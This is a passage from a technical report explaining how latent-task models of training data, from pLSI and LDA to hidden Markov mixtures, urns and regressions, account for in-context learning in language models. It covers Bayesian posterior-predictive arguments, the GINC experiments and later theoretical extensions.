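# Latent-variable models of training data for studying in-context learning, from topic models to mixtures of tasks

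## Hidden tasks, topic models and the prediction rule they imply

In-context learning is a language model's improvement at a task from information in its prompt, with the network's weights fixed. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word will usually supply the fourth translation. One line of research tries to explain this ability through the training data, treating each training sequence as if it were generated by drawing a hidden task and then drawing tokens given that task. To predict such data well, a network has to use the early tokens as evidence about the task, and a prompt made of worked examples provides the same kind of evidence.

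The two-step model is older than language models; computer scientists were using it around 2000 to find the topics of documents. Xie and colleagues applied it to language models, and the Stanford AI Lab has explained their work on its blog. Researchers have since trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind most current language models) on artificial data generated by such models, including mixtures of regressions, Markov chains and urns. Different papers call the hidden variable a topic, concept or source; this report uses "latent task" for all of them. The training mixture is the set of latent tasks in the training data, together with their frequencies.

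### Next-token prediction, in-context learning and induction heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave that token probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses at each position, so we can check whether a model predicts the hundredth token better than the tenth.

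*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, used "in-context learning" for an inner loop that runs within a single sequence, without gradient updates. Pretraining is the outer loop. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two common ways of measuring in-context learning. Some researchers put several solved examples of a task in the prompt and count correct answers. Others measure how far the loss falls as the context gets longer. Olsson and colleagues subtract the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. The loss-based measure is cruder because it does not single out any particular skill, but it is easier to connect to theory because, for data with a known structure, one can calculate exactly how much each extra token of context should help.

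Induction heads are the best-known mechanism for using context. A transformer's attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so in the sequence A B C A B it predicts C. This takes two heads in different layers. First, a previous-token head writes each token's identity into the next position, so the position holding C also records that B came before it. The induction head at the second B then finds that record, attends to C and raises C's probability. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer would not be enough because C and the second B share no information until the earlier layer adds it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that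 the mechanism becomes more complicated in larger models but still works by matching repeated subsequences.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must make that token more likely. Because the string is random, the head can't be relying on memorized phrases. The rule works for any tokens. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat on the mat". Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, though their evidence was much stronger for small models.

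### Topic models

Hofmann (1999), in *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Indexing*, set out to improve document search, where literal keyword matching misses synonyms and confuses the senses of ambiguous words. Hofmann's model generates each observed word in three steps: select a document $d$, pick a topic $z$ with probability $P(z|d)$, and generate a word $w$ with probability $P(w|z)$. Only the document and the word are visible. Summing over the topics that could have produced the word gives

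$$P(w|d)=\sum_z P(w|z)\,P(z|d).$$

All documents in the collection thus share the same topics, but each mixes them in its own proportions. Hofmann fitted a model with 128 topics to 15,862 broadcast news stories. Of the two topics most likely to produce the word "flight", one had "plane", "airport" and "crash" among its top words and the other had "space", "shuttle" and "astronauts".

Another demonstration in the same paper comes close to in-context learning, because the words of a query jointly determine its inferred topic while the fitted topics stay fixed. Hofmann took the query "aid, food, medical, people, UN, war" and estimated which of four news topics it came from. On its own, "UN" pointed to the war in Bosnia. The other words pointed to the refugee crisis in Rwanda, and after some rounds of estimation the model reassigned "UN" to Rwanda as well.

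*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) identified two faults in this scheme. Hofmann's $d$ is an index into the list of training documents, so the model has no natural way to assign a probability to a document outside the list. The number of parameters also grows with the list, which makes the model prone to overfitting. With $k$ topics, a vocabulary of $V$ words and $M$ documents, it needs $kV+kM$ parameters. Latent Dirichlet allocation instead draws each document's topic weights $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative weights that sum to one. For each word, it then draws a topic $z_n$ according to $\theta$ and a word $w_n$ from that topic. This model has $k+kV$ parameters however large the corpus, and it can assign a probability to a new document by treating the document's topic weights as another draw from the same Dirichlet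 distribution.

### One task for the sequence, or one topic for each word

Readers coming from topic models to the transformer experiments can easily confuse mixtures with latent Dirichlet allocation. Suppose urn 1 gives tokens a, b and c probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and urn 2 gives them (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). A mixture picks one urn by a fair coin toss and draws the whole sequence from it with replacement, so a long sequence contains either about 70% a's or about 10% a's. Latent Dirichlet allocation gives each sequence a weight $\theta$ and chooses an urn again for every token, picking urn 1 with probability $\theta$. The long-run share of a's is then $0.1+0.6\,\theta$, which can be anything from 10% to 70%.

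In symbols, a mixture of this kind (Blei and colleagues call it a mixture of unigrams) gives a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the probability

$$p(x)=\sum_z p(z)\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i|z),$$

and latent Dirichlet allocation gives it

$$p(x)=\int p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n\Big(\sum_{z_i}p(z_i|\theta)\,p(x_i|z_i)\Big)\,d\theta .$$

In the mixture model, the sum over topics is outside the product over words, so each document has one topic. Blei and colleagues judged this too limiting for real document collections, so latent Dirichlet allocation moves the sum inside the product, which lets words in the same document come from different topics.

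The structures are still related. After summing over per-word topics, the bracket is a distribution over words that depends on $\theta$, and Blei and colleagues accordingly describe their model as a continuous mixture of unigrams. Latent Dirichlet allocation therefore fits the pattern "draw a latent task, then draw the tokens" if the latent task is the document's weights $\theta$ rather than the topic of any word. Most of the synthetic experiments use the simpler kind of mixture. For example, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies a "random topic model" in which one topic generates the whole document, which in 2003 was called a mixture of unigrams.

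### De Finetti's theorem

Hidden variables are common in models that ignore word order for a mathematical reason. A random sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items does not change its probability. Sequences from the two-urn mixture are exchangeable, but their tokens are not independent. For example, a, a, b and b, a, a both have probability 0.05. The first token is a with probability 0.4, but if it is a, the second is a with probability 0.625, because the first draw is evidence for urn 1.

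De Finetti's theorem runs in the opposite direction. Start with any infinite exchangeable sequence, whatever its origin. Its probabilities are exactly those of a process that first draws a latent variable $z$ from some distribution and then draws the items independently from one distribution fixed by $z$:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int p(z)\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i|z)\,dz \quad\text{for every } n.$$

Modeling documents as bags of words that could be extended indefinitely therefore implies a mixture model. Blei and colleagues based their topic model on this argument.

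The theorem shows only that the data are distributed as if a hidden $z$ had generated them. It does not imply that a physical urn exists, that $z$ has only a few possible values, or that those values match anything a person would recognise as a topic. Blei and colleagues likewise make no "epistemological claims" for their topics beyond their usefulness in describing word distributions. The theorem also depends on the sequence being infinite. For example, if two cards are drawn without replacement from a deck of one red and one black card, their colours are exchangeable because red-black and black-red are equally likely, but no mixture of independent draws can guarantee that the cards differ.

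Text is not exchangeable, since the order of its words matters. Versions of the theorem exist for weaker symmetries, including one for Markov chains, so some order-sensitive data is also guaranteed to have a hidden-task form. For ordinary prose, the two-step model is an assumption about how documents arise, and whether it is a good one is an empirical question.

### The posterior predictive

Suppose the data does have the two-step form, with or without exchangeability. The probability of a context is an average over latent tasks,

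$$p(x_{1:t})=\int p(x_{1:t}|z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

where $x_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ tokens. The probability of the next token is the probability of the longer sequence divided by that of the shorter one:

$$p(x_{t+1}|x_{1:t})=\frac{\int p(x_{t+1}|x_{1:t},z)\,p(x_{1:t}|z)\,p(z)\,dz}{\int p(x_{1:t}|z')\,p(z')\,dz'} .$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(x_{1:t}|z)\,p(z)$ divided by the denominator is the posterior $p(z|x_{1:t})$, the probability of the task given the context. Hence

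$$p(x_{t+1}|x_{1:t})=\int p(x_{t+1}|x_{1:t},z)\;p(z|x_{1:t})\,dz .$$

This is the posterior predictive. It averages the forecasts under each task, weighted by that task's probability given the context.

Nothing so far mentions neural networks. The connection comes from the loss. Let $q$ be a model's forecast after some context and $p$ the true distribution of the next token after that context. The model's expected loss there is

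$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy of $p$, does not depend on the model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs $p$, and on two-step data $p$ is the posterior predictive. Cagnetta and Christensen give this proof for topics. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, make the same argument for token sequences in general and draw the conclusion in their title: a model that minimises next-token loss on such data will adapt to its context, whether it is a transformer or a recurrent network.

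The argument describes the minimum of the loss and assumes that the network can represent it and that training reaches it. A real network might stop well short. The argument also covers only sequences from the training distribution, and Riechers and colleagues leave other sequences to future work. Within those limits, they checked it by training transformers on small artificial sources whose ideal loss they could calculate at every position. The measured loss curves converged to the calculated ones as training went on.

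One of those sources is a bag of $N$ coins with evenly spaced biases, and each sequence records the flips of a single coin. If a network trained on this data receives flips of a fair coin, its loss rises at first because the first flip, whether heads or tails, is evidence for a biased coin. The loss falls again once enough flips of both kinds have accumulated. The loss of a network trained only on the fair coin would not rise and fall this way. How well a model learns one task in context therefore depends on every other task in the training mixture, because the posterior weight is divided among all the tasks.

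The same paper uses the hidden-task picture to explain when induction heads are useful. Suppose half the training text concerns Mr. Dursley and half Mr. Wonka, with stretches of filler in between. Before any name has appeared, the token after "Mr." is equally likely to be either name. After one "Mr. Wonka" it is certain, and an induction head predicts it correctly by copying what followed "Mr." last time. Here, copying from the context and inferring which source the text comes from are the same computation. Riechers and colleagues saw the familiar bump in the training loss when transformers learned this, but also saw it in a recurrent network, which suggests that the abrupt change has as much to do with the data as with attention.

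### The memorising and the generalising predictor

The posterior predictive depends on the prior $p(z)$, the distribution over tasks before any context. In an experiment there are two natural candidates for it. The experimenter usually draws $D$ tasks from some wide distribution, fixes them, and generates all the training sequences from those $D$. The number $D$ is the task diversity. The tasks in the training mixture are the seen tasks, and fresh draws from the wide distribution are unseen ones. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, define a predictor for each choice of prior. The memorising predictor averages over the $D$ training tasks $w_1,\dots,w_D$ alone:

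$$M(x_{t+1}|x_{1:t})=\sum_{k=1}^{D}p(w_k|x_{1:t})\,p(x_{t+1}|x_{1:t},w_k).$$

The generalising predictor averages over the whole distribution from which the experimenter drew them:

$$G(x_{t+1}|x_{1:t})=\int p(w|x_{1:t})\,p(x_{t+1}|x_{1:t},w)\,dw .$$

The step from $M$ to $G$ resembles the step from Hofmann to Blei and colleagues, with a distribution taking the place of a list.

For urns, both predictors have simple formulas. The memorising predictor uses the posterior over known urns. If the wide distribution treats all possible urns over $K$ tokens as equally likely, the generalising predictor reduces to the add-one rule, which adds one to each token's count and divides by the sum of the new counts. After $t$ tokens, of which $C_a$ were a, the probability that the next token is a is $(C_a+1)/(t+K)$. This follows because the uniform prior is a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters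 equal to one. Each observed token raises its own parameter by one, and the mean probability of a token under a Dirichlet is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters.

In the two-urn example, each urn has prior probability one half. Urn 1 produces the context a, a, b with probability $0.7\times0.7\times0.2=0.098$ and urn 2 with probability $0.1\times0.1\times0.2=0.002$, so the posterior for urn 1 is $0.098/0.100=0.98$. The memorising predictor then assigns probability $0.98\times0.7+0.02\times0.1\approx0.69$ to a, close to the true value of 0.7 under urn 1. The add-one rule assigns it $(2+1)/(3+3)=0.5$. If the sequence comes from urn 1, the memorising predictor has the lower expected loss on the next token because it uses the two candidate urns. Its loss is 0.803 nats, compared with 0.884 for add-one and a minimum possible loss of 0.802.

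Now suppose an urn that was not in training produces ten b's in a row. Both training urns give b probability 0.2, so the ten tokens don't help distinguish between them, and the posterior stays at one half each. The memorising predictor gives b 0.2, and would still do so after a thousand b's, because its forecast is always a weighted average of the training urns. The add-one rule gives b $11/13$, or about 0.85. If the new urn's probabilities are (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), the expected loss on the next token is 1.54 nats for the memorising predictor and 0.41 for add-one. Giving each token one third would result in a loss of 1.10, so relying on the wrong urns is worse here than assuming nothing about the urn.

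| Context | Predictor | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, b | Memorising | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| a, a, b | Generalising (add-one) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| ten b's | Memorising | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| ten b's | Generalising (add-one) | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The predictors also differ in how fast they improve with context. In the urn example, each a multiplies the odds for urn 1 by seven and each c divides them by seven, so the odds for the wrong urn shrink exponentially. Cagnetta and Christensen prove this for topics in general and estimate that identifying one of $D$ random topics takes on the order of $\log D$ tokens, or about nine for 8,192 topics. The add-one rule improves more slowly because it has to estimate a whole distribution. On unseen topics, its excess loss shrinks only like $(K-1)/(2t)$ in long contexts, and with a vocabulary of 64 it is still 0.15 nats above the floor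 after 128 tokens. However, its loss does not depend on which topics the training data contained.

With a finite training mixture, the loss argument of the previous pages shows that only the memorising predictor minimises the training loss. A network that behaves like the generalising predictor on such data has a higher loss. (If every training sequence came with a fresh task, the training mixture would be the wide distribution itself and the two predictors would be the same.) But minimising the loss barely constrains predictions after sequences that are very rare in training. Ten b's in a row have a probability of about one in ten million under either training urn, so a network could predict almost anything after them with almost no increase in training loss. What networks do with unseen tasks therefore depends largely on training and architecture, and probability theory alone can't determine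 it.

The names of the two predictors vary by setting. In linear regression, where a task is a weight vector $w$ and each example is an input $x$ with the output $w^{\top}x$ plus noise, the memorising predictor is called dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. It averages the $D$ training vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples in the prompt. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which fits a linear function while keeping its coefficients small. For Markov chains, some papers call the two predictors retrieval and inference. Cagnetta and Christensen object to the word "memorising" and prefer "specialised", because this predictor stores the $D$ topics rather than the individual training documents and so handles new documents on old topics well. The objection is reasonable, but "memorising" remains the common term, and it is accurate enough if it is understood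 to mean memorising tasks.

Most of the research uses four data models. In each, one latent task governs the whole sequence. One exception is a classification setting that Wurgaft and colleagues also study, in which a single sequence combines several item-label pairs from the training set.

| Data model | Latent task | How the sequence arises once the task is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Topics or urns | A probability distribution over tokens | Independent draws from that distribution |
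| Hidden Markov models | The transition and output probabilities of one model | An unseen state moves from step to step and emits a token each time |
| Linear regressions | A weight vector | Random inputs, each followed by its weighted sum plus noise |
| Markov chains | A transition matrix | Each state depends only on the one before it, through the matrix |

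## Proofs that inferring a hidden task produces in-context learning

The argument that a well-trained model outputs the posterior predictive applies only to sequences from the training distribution, but few-shot prompts rarely look like training text. A biography usually moves from a person's name to their nationality and then to their occupation. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" on separate lines jumps from a nationality to another name, which is rare in ordinary text. GPT-3 still predicts "Polish" as the most likely next word. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proved in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that, under certain conditions, a model can infer the hidden task despite this mismatch. Later theorists have mostly extended their proof or relaxed its assumptions.

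### The data model and its assumptions

Xie and colleagues generate each document by first drawing a latent task $z$, which they call a concept, from a prior $p(z)$. The task sets the transition matrix of a hidden Markov model, which then produces the whole document.

A prompt joins $n$ independent examples that share one task, $z^*$. Each example has $k$ tokens. The first $k-1$ are the input and the last is the output. The first hidden state of each example comes from a separate starting distribution, and the hidden Markov model for $z^*$ produces the rest. A delimiter token, such as a line break, separates the examples. The prompt ends with a test input $x$ without its output.

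Xie and colleagues assume that the language model has learned the pretraining distribution $p$ exactly. Given $n$ examples $S_n$ and a new input $x$, the model answers with the $y$ that maximizes $p(y|S_n,x)$. The best possible answer is the most likely $y$ under the process that generated the prompt. The proof has to show that these two answers agree once $n$ is large. Textbook theorems about posterior convergence are not enough to show this, because they typically assume that observations are independent or come from the model's own distribution, and a prompt satisfies neither assumption.

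The proof also needs five assumptions about the data:

1. Certain hidden states always emit the delimiter, and no other state ever does.
2. Delimiters say little about the task. No rival task moves to a delimiter state much more readily than $z^*$ does.
3. The examples start in plausible places. The prompt's starting distribution is close to the distribution of states that $z^*$ would produce after a delimiter.
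4. The prompt's task belongs to the family of tasks behind the training data.
5. Nothing in the prompt is impossible under $z^*$. Any hidden state can start a document or follow any other state with some minimum probability, some state can emit each token, and the prior covers the whole family of tasks.

### How the rival tasks lose their weight

The proof begins by expanding the posterior predictive over tasks. Dividing every term by the same constant, $p(S_n,x|z^*)$, does not change which answer is likeliest, so

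$$p(y|S_n,x)\;\propto\;\int p(y|S_n,x,z)\;e^{\,n\,r_n(z)}\;p(z)\,dz,\qquad r_n(z)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(S_n,x|z)}{p(S_n,x|z^*)} .$$

The exponential equals one for the prompt's own task, $z^*$. If $r_n(z)$ converges to a negative number for every other task, the exponentials for those tasks shrink to zero as $n$ grows, and only the forecast under $z^*$ remains. The prior does not affect the limit because it stays fixed as $n$ grows.

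The hard part is showing that $r_n(z)$ becomes negative. If the examples were independent under the pretraining distribution, $r_n(z)$ would be an average of $n$ separate log-likelihood ratios, and the law of large numbers would finish the proof. They are not independent, since the hidden state carries over from one example to the next. A delimiter reveals that the state is one of the delimiter states but not which one. Xie and colleagues use the bounds on delimiter transitions to show that treating the examples as independent changes the log-likelihood ratio by no more than a constant per example. They then split the remaining average into the information in each of the example's $k$ tokens. The result is the distinguishability condition, which must hold for every rival $z$:

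$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(z^*\|z)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}} .$$

The left side is the evidence against the rival in one example. The term $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prompt's distribution for token $j$ and the rival's, given the tokens before it. The right side is the error from joining the examples unnaturally. The term $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is $\log(1/c)$, where $c$ is a lower bound on the probability of any starting state under $z^*$. The term $\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$ grows with how much the tasks can differ in their use of delimiters.

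For example, suppose $c$ is 0.05, rivals move to a delimiter state at most twice as readily as $z^*$, and the probabilities of starting a document in a delimiter state vary by a factor of at most 1.5. The error formula then gives $\log 20+2\log 2+\log 1.5\approx4.8$ nats per example. If each token carries 0.5 nats of evidence against a rival, an example needs at least ten tokens, or 5.0 nats, to exceed this error. At that length, the rival's log-odds fall by at least 0.2 per example in the long run, so after thirty examples it has about 0.002 of the true task's likelihood.

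Both sides of the condition are measured in nats per example, so adding more examples can't make a failing prompt meet it. Lengthening the examples can, because each extra token adds evidence while the error from the join stays the same. Inputs therefore help even when they carry no information about the mapping from input to output. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Its error terms are worst-case bounds, so a model might succeed on prompts that don't meet it.

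Once only $z^*$ remains, the model could still be wrong about the hidden state in which the test input starts. The assumption about plausible starting states keeps this error too small to change the most likely answer. This proves the theorem that the model's error rate approaches the lowest any predictor could achieve as $n$ grows. The theorem doesn't give the number of examples this takes, and it covers only the model's top answer, so the model's probabilities could remain somewhat inaccurate.

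### Tasks too similar to tell apart

If tasks vary continuously, the condition must fail for some alternatives to $z^*$, because examples provide almost no evidence against tasks arbitrarily close to $z^*$. These tasks keep their weight however long the prompt is. But a task keeps its weight only if its total divergence from $z^*$ over an example is below the error terms, so it predicts nearly the same tokens as $z^*$ and adds little error.

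This argument leaves a gap, because a rival task might match $z^*$ on every input token and differ only on the output, the only token scored. Xie and colleagues close the gap with two theorems. In the first, they assume that the divergences vary smoothly with the task, so a rival task close to $z^*$ at most positions can't be far from it at the last. In the second, they give the test input a random length, which spreads the score over all positions from the second to the $k$th, although the examples in the prompt keep their fixed length.

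In both cases the excess error shrinks as examples get longer. Xie and colleagues describe the rate as roughly $1/k$. But their bound applies a function to a $1/k$ term, and that function behaves like a square root near zero, so for very long examples the guaranteed rate is closer to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning). Its training set has 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, and each document is drawn from one of five equally likely latent tasks. Each hidden state pairs an entity (such as a person) with a property (such as nationality), and a ten-by-ten table gives the token for each pair. The entity usually stays the same from one step to the next while the property changes. The five tasks differ only in the transition matrix for properties.

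The prompts had between 0 and 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens. The correct answer was always the likeliest output, so a perfect predictor would score 100%. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts, for both transformers and LSTMs (an older type of recurrent network). These are the results for 64 examples of ten tokens:

| Model | Validation loss, 50-token vocabulary | Accuracy, 50 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens | Accuracy, 150 tokens |
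|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60% | 67% | 93% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81% | 85% | 98% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 85% | 89% | 98% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 96% | 96% | 99% |

On the smallest vocabulary, the 12- and 16-layer transformers have equal loss but accuracies of 81% and 85%. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models may get better at in-context learning in ways the loss does not capture. This comparison is weak evidence, since the 95% intervals are 81 ± 7 and 85 ± 3. The LSTM is much better evidence that loss can miss differences in in-context learning, because its loss is slightly worse than that of the larger transformers but its accuracy is more than ten points higher. Prompts are rare under the training distribution, so two models can have nearly the same loss and still respond to prompts differently. Xie and colleagues suggest that the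 LSTM does well because its structure resembles a hidden Markov model.

They also removed parts of the set-up one at a time, using the four-layer transformer and the smallest vocabulary. When all the training documents came from a single task, extra examples in the prompt did not help. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, so exposure to every possible pair of neighbouring tokens was not enough without a mixture of tasks to infer.

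In-context learning failed again when the prompts came from five new random tasks outside the training mixture. Some later papers cite GINC as showing that models succeed on unseen concepts, but in this experiment the model failed on them. This failure is expected of the memorising predictor, which can only reweight the five training tasks. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the prompt's task is in the family. In later experiments with many more training tasks, networks could succeed on unseen tasks.

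GINC also reproduced two oddities of large language models. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a variant with more predictable transitions, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, and accuracy recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unnatural joins between examples mislead the model until it has seen enough evidence about the task.

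They also looked for the effect of example length in GPT-3, using short passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Five long examples gave 70.7% accuracy and five short ones gave 69.8%, even though the short ones were more like the test passages. The difference is in the predicted direction but is too small to be strong evidence.

### How many examples are enough

A theorem about infinitely many examples doesn't explain why a few are often enough. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a version for finite prompts. They used the "probably approximately correct" learning framework, in which a learner must come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible error with probability at least $1-\delta$. They showed that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

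Their latent tasks can be any distributions over text, with no need for hidden Markov models. In exchange, they assume that text before and after a line break is nearly independent once the task is fixed, that every token has at least some probability $c$ after every context, and that no task is too rare in the training mixture. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest divergence, over one whole example, between the true task and any rival. In the simplest case, where text on the two sides of a line break is exactly independent, their central lemma says that with high probability

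$$\frac{p(\text{prompt}|z)}{p(\text{prompt}|z^*)}<\exp\!\Big(-\frac n2\Big(\Delta-8\log\frac1c\Big)\Big).$$

This has the same form as the result of Xie and colleagues: evidence per example, minus a penalty for the joins, multiplied by the number of examples. (The main theorem states the threshold for $\Delta$ without the factor of eight, but its proof depends on the lemma, so the larger threshold is the safer one.)

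The assumptions that Wies and colleagues call mild can be hard to satisfy. If the rarest token has a probability of one in a million, the divergence between tasks must exceed about 110 nats per example. For examples of 20 tokens with a divergence of 150 nats, the formula in their proof requires about 160 examples for 95% confidence. The theorem shows that the number of examples needed grows slowly as the accuracy requirement tightens, but it doesn't explain how models succeed with three or four.

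The lemma still holds for prompts with randomly flipped labels, because the model can identify the task from the inputs alone. It then answers with the labels it learned for that task in training. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning one. Their theorem therefore covers only tasks in the training mixture, and they leave new tasks as an open question.

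They replace exact pretraining with approximate pretraining, which is more realistic, but they still require every next-token probability to be within a small error after every possible context, including contexts that almost never occur in training. A low average loss does not guarantee this, as the LSTM and the transformers on GINC illustrate.

### Why the loss falls along the context

For sequences that do come from the training distribution, a much simpler argument applies. Riechers and colleagues consider stationary sources, whose statistics are the same at every position. Let $h_\ell$ be the lowest achievable expected loss on token $\ell$, given all the tokens before it. Then

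$$h_{\ell+1}\le h_\ell .$$

The reason is that a predictor of token $\ell+1$ could ignore the first token of its context. It would then face the same problem as predicting token $\ell$, because shifting a stationary source by one position doesn't change its distribution. Access to the extra token therefore can't make the best predictor worse. A mixture of stationary sources is also stationary, so the inequality holds for mixtures too.

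How long the loss keeps falling depends on the source. For flips of one known coin, it doesn't fall. For a single Markov chain, it reaches its floor after one token, because the current state contains everything useful about the past. In a mixture, the loss can keep falling as long as the context helps to tell the sources apart. In the two-urn example, the best possible loss is 1.05 nats on the first token and approaches 0.80 in long contexts. These are averages over the mixture, and the loss on a single task can rise for a while, as it does for the fair coin among biased ones.

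The total cost of not knowing the task also has a limit. The mixture's probability for a sequence is a sum over tasks, so it is at least as large as the term for the true task:

$$p(x_{1:t})\ge p(z^*)\,p(x_{1:t}|z^*)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log p(x_{1:t})\le-\log p(x_{1:t}|z^*)+\log\frac1{p(z^*)} .$$

Over the whole sequence, the ideal predictor's total log loss is at most $\log(1/p(z^*))$ nats higher than that of a predictor that knew the task from the start, where $p(z^*)$ is the task's prior probability. This is 0.69 nats for two equally likely urns and about 9 for 8,192 equally likely topics. The bound is useful only for tasks with nonzero prior probability. If the prior covers only a finite list of training tasks, every other task has zero probability.

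### Unseen tasks built from familiar parts

Xie and colleagues suggested one way around this. If a task combines several components, such as a meaning and a sentence structure, a model might handle new combinations of components it has already learned. Hahn and Goyal (2023) developed a theory of this kind in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, replacing the list of tasks with a grammar that builds documents from reusable operations, such as "give the capital of this country" or "do the same for each item". A document's structure is a tree of operations, and a tree with $D$ nodes has a probability of at least $e^{-\rho D}$ for some constant $\rho$. A task that never occurred in training can therefore have a positive prior if the grammar can express it.

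Their main theorem adds up the ideal predictor's mistakes as the prompt grows from one example to $n$. On average over the choice of inputs, the total is at most a constant times

$$R_n+D ,$$

where $D$ is now the size of the smallest tree that expresses the task. $R_n$ measures how much more complex it is to repeat an operation $n$ times than to perform it once. The reasoning resembles the inequality above. If the predictor's top answer is wrong, the right answer had a probability of at most one half, so each mistake costs at least 0.69 nats. The prior of the structured explanation limits the total cost, and hence the number of mistakes. Simple tasks need few examples and complicated ones need more.

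The guarantee depends on the grammar being able to repeat an operation while keeping $R_n$ small. In ordinary context-free grammars, $R_n$ is infinite for more than one repetition, so the bound is useless. Hahn and Goyal point out that Xie and colleagues rely on a similar feature in their explanation without naming it. Xie and colleagues' documents keep to one kind of text while moving between entities, like a series of biographies, and a few-shot prompt has much the same layout.

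To test the theory, Hahn and Goyal trained transformers with up to 85 million parameters on data from a small artificial world, usually with 30 objects and 10 functions that map objects to objects. Transformers trained on a close copy of GINC's design could not solve any of the test tasks. Those trained on lists of inputs and outputs learned to apply a single function from examples but nothing more complex. Only those trained on documents generated by small random programs with loops and variables scored above chance on every group of tasks. When Hahn and Goyal removed either the loops or the step that introduces new variables, in-context learning disappeared.

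They also kept two of the functions from appearing in the same training document. On most tasks that needed both, accuracy dropped only slightly, which suggests that the networks could combine skills they had learned separately. Even the largest network could not apply one function to the result of the other in a single step, but the smallest succeeded when the prompt included the intermediate result before the answer. A second theorem predicts this benefit, because each step then requires the model to identify only one function.

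These experiments support the theory's account of which data produce flexible in-context learning, but the artificial documents repeat their structure far more than ordinary prose does. The theorems concern an ideal predictor with unlimited data and capacity, and Hahn and Goyal leave open whether the results extend to real networks with finite data.

### Putting new tokens into old patterns

A task can be new because its symbols are new, as when a model that has learned to reverse lists of certain letters is given a list of letters it has never seen in that role. Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023), in *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, studied this case with a clone-structured causal graph, a type of hidden Markov model. Each hidden state always emits the same token, and each token has several hidden states ("clones") for the different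 contexts it appears in. The learned model is a graph, so the researchers could inspect it directly.

On GINC, the graph's states formed five clusters, one for each latent task, and a prompt moved the model into the right cluster. With 50 clones per token, accuracy was at least 95% for examples of eight or ten tokens, even when the prompt had no complete examples. The model failed on unseen tasks, as the transformers and LSTMs had.

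Swaminathan and colleagues then added a mechanism called rebinding. When the model confidently predicts one token but the input contains another, rebinding keeps the graph of transitions between states and changes which tokens the relevant states emit. A circuit for reversing A, B, C, D, E can thus reverse K, M, N, P, R. They trained the model on 13 list and matrix operations and tested it on lists and matrices of new tokens. The best version could infer the operation from one worked example and apply it to a new input. Without rebinding, inference over the hidden states did not give the correct completion.

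This extends the hidden-task account to new tokens but not to new operations, since all 13 operations were in the training data. It also doesn't address GINC's unseen tasks, which use familiar tokens with unfamiliar transitions. The work consists of experiments on a model unlike a transformer and includes no proof. Rebinding changes the model's emission probabilities at test time, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed during in-context learning. Swaminathan and colleagues conjecture that a transformer could achieve the same effect through its activations, but did not test this.

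### The Bayes gap and the posterior variance

The proofs by Xie and colleagues and by Hahn and Goyal start from an ideal predictor, and Wies and colleagues assume that training produces a nearly ideal one. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, asked how close a trained network gets to the ideal. Their data model generates each training prompt by drawing a family of tasks, such as linear or nonlinear regressions, and then a new function $f$ from that family. The prompt contains random inputs with noisy values of $f$.

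Let $M$ be the network's prediction for a new input $x$ and $B$ the average of $f(x)$ under the posterior given the context. Averaged over contexts and functions, the squared error splits into two parts:

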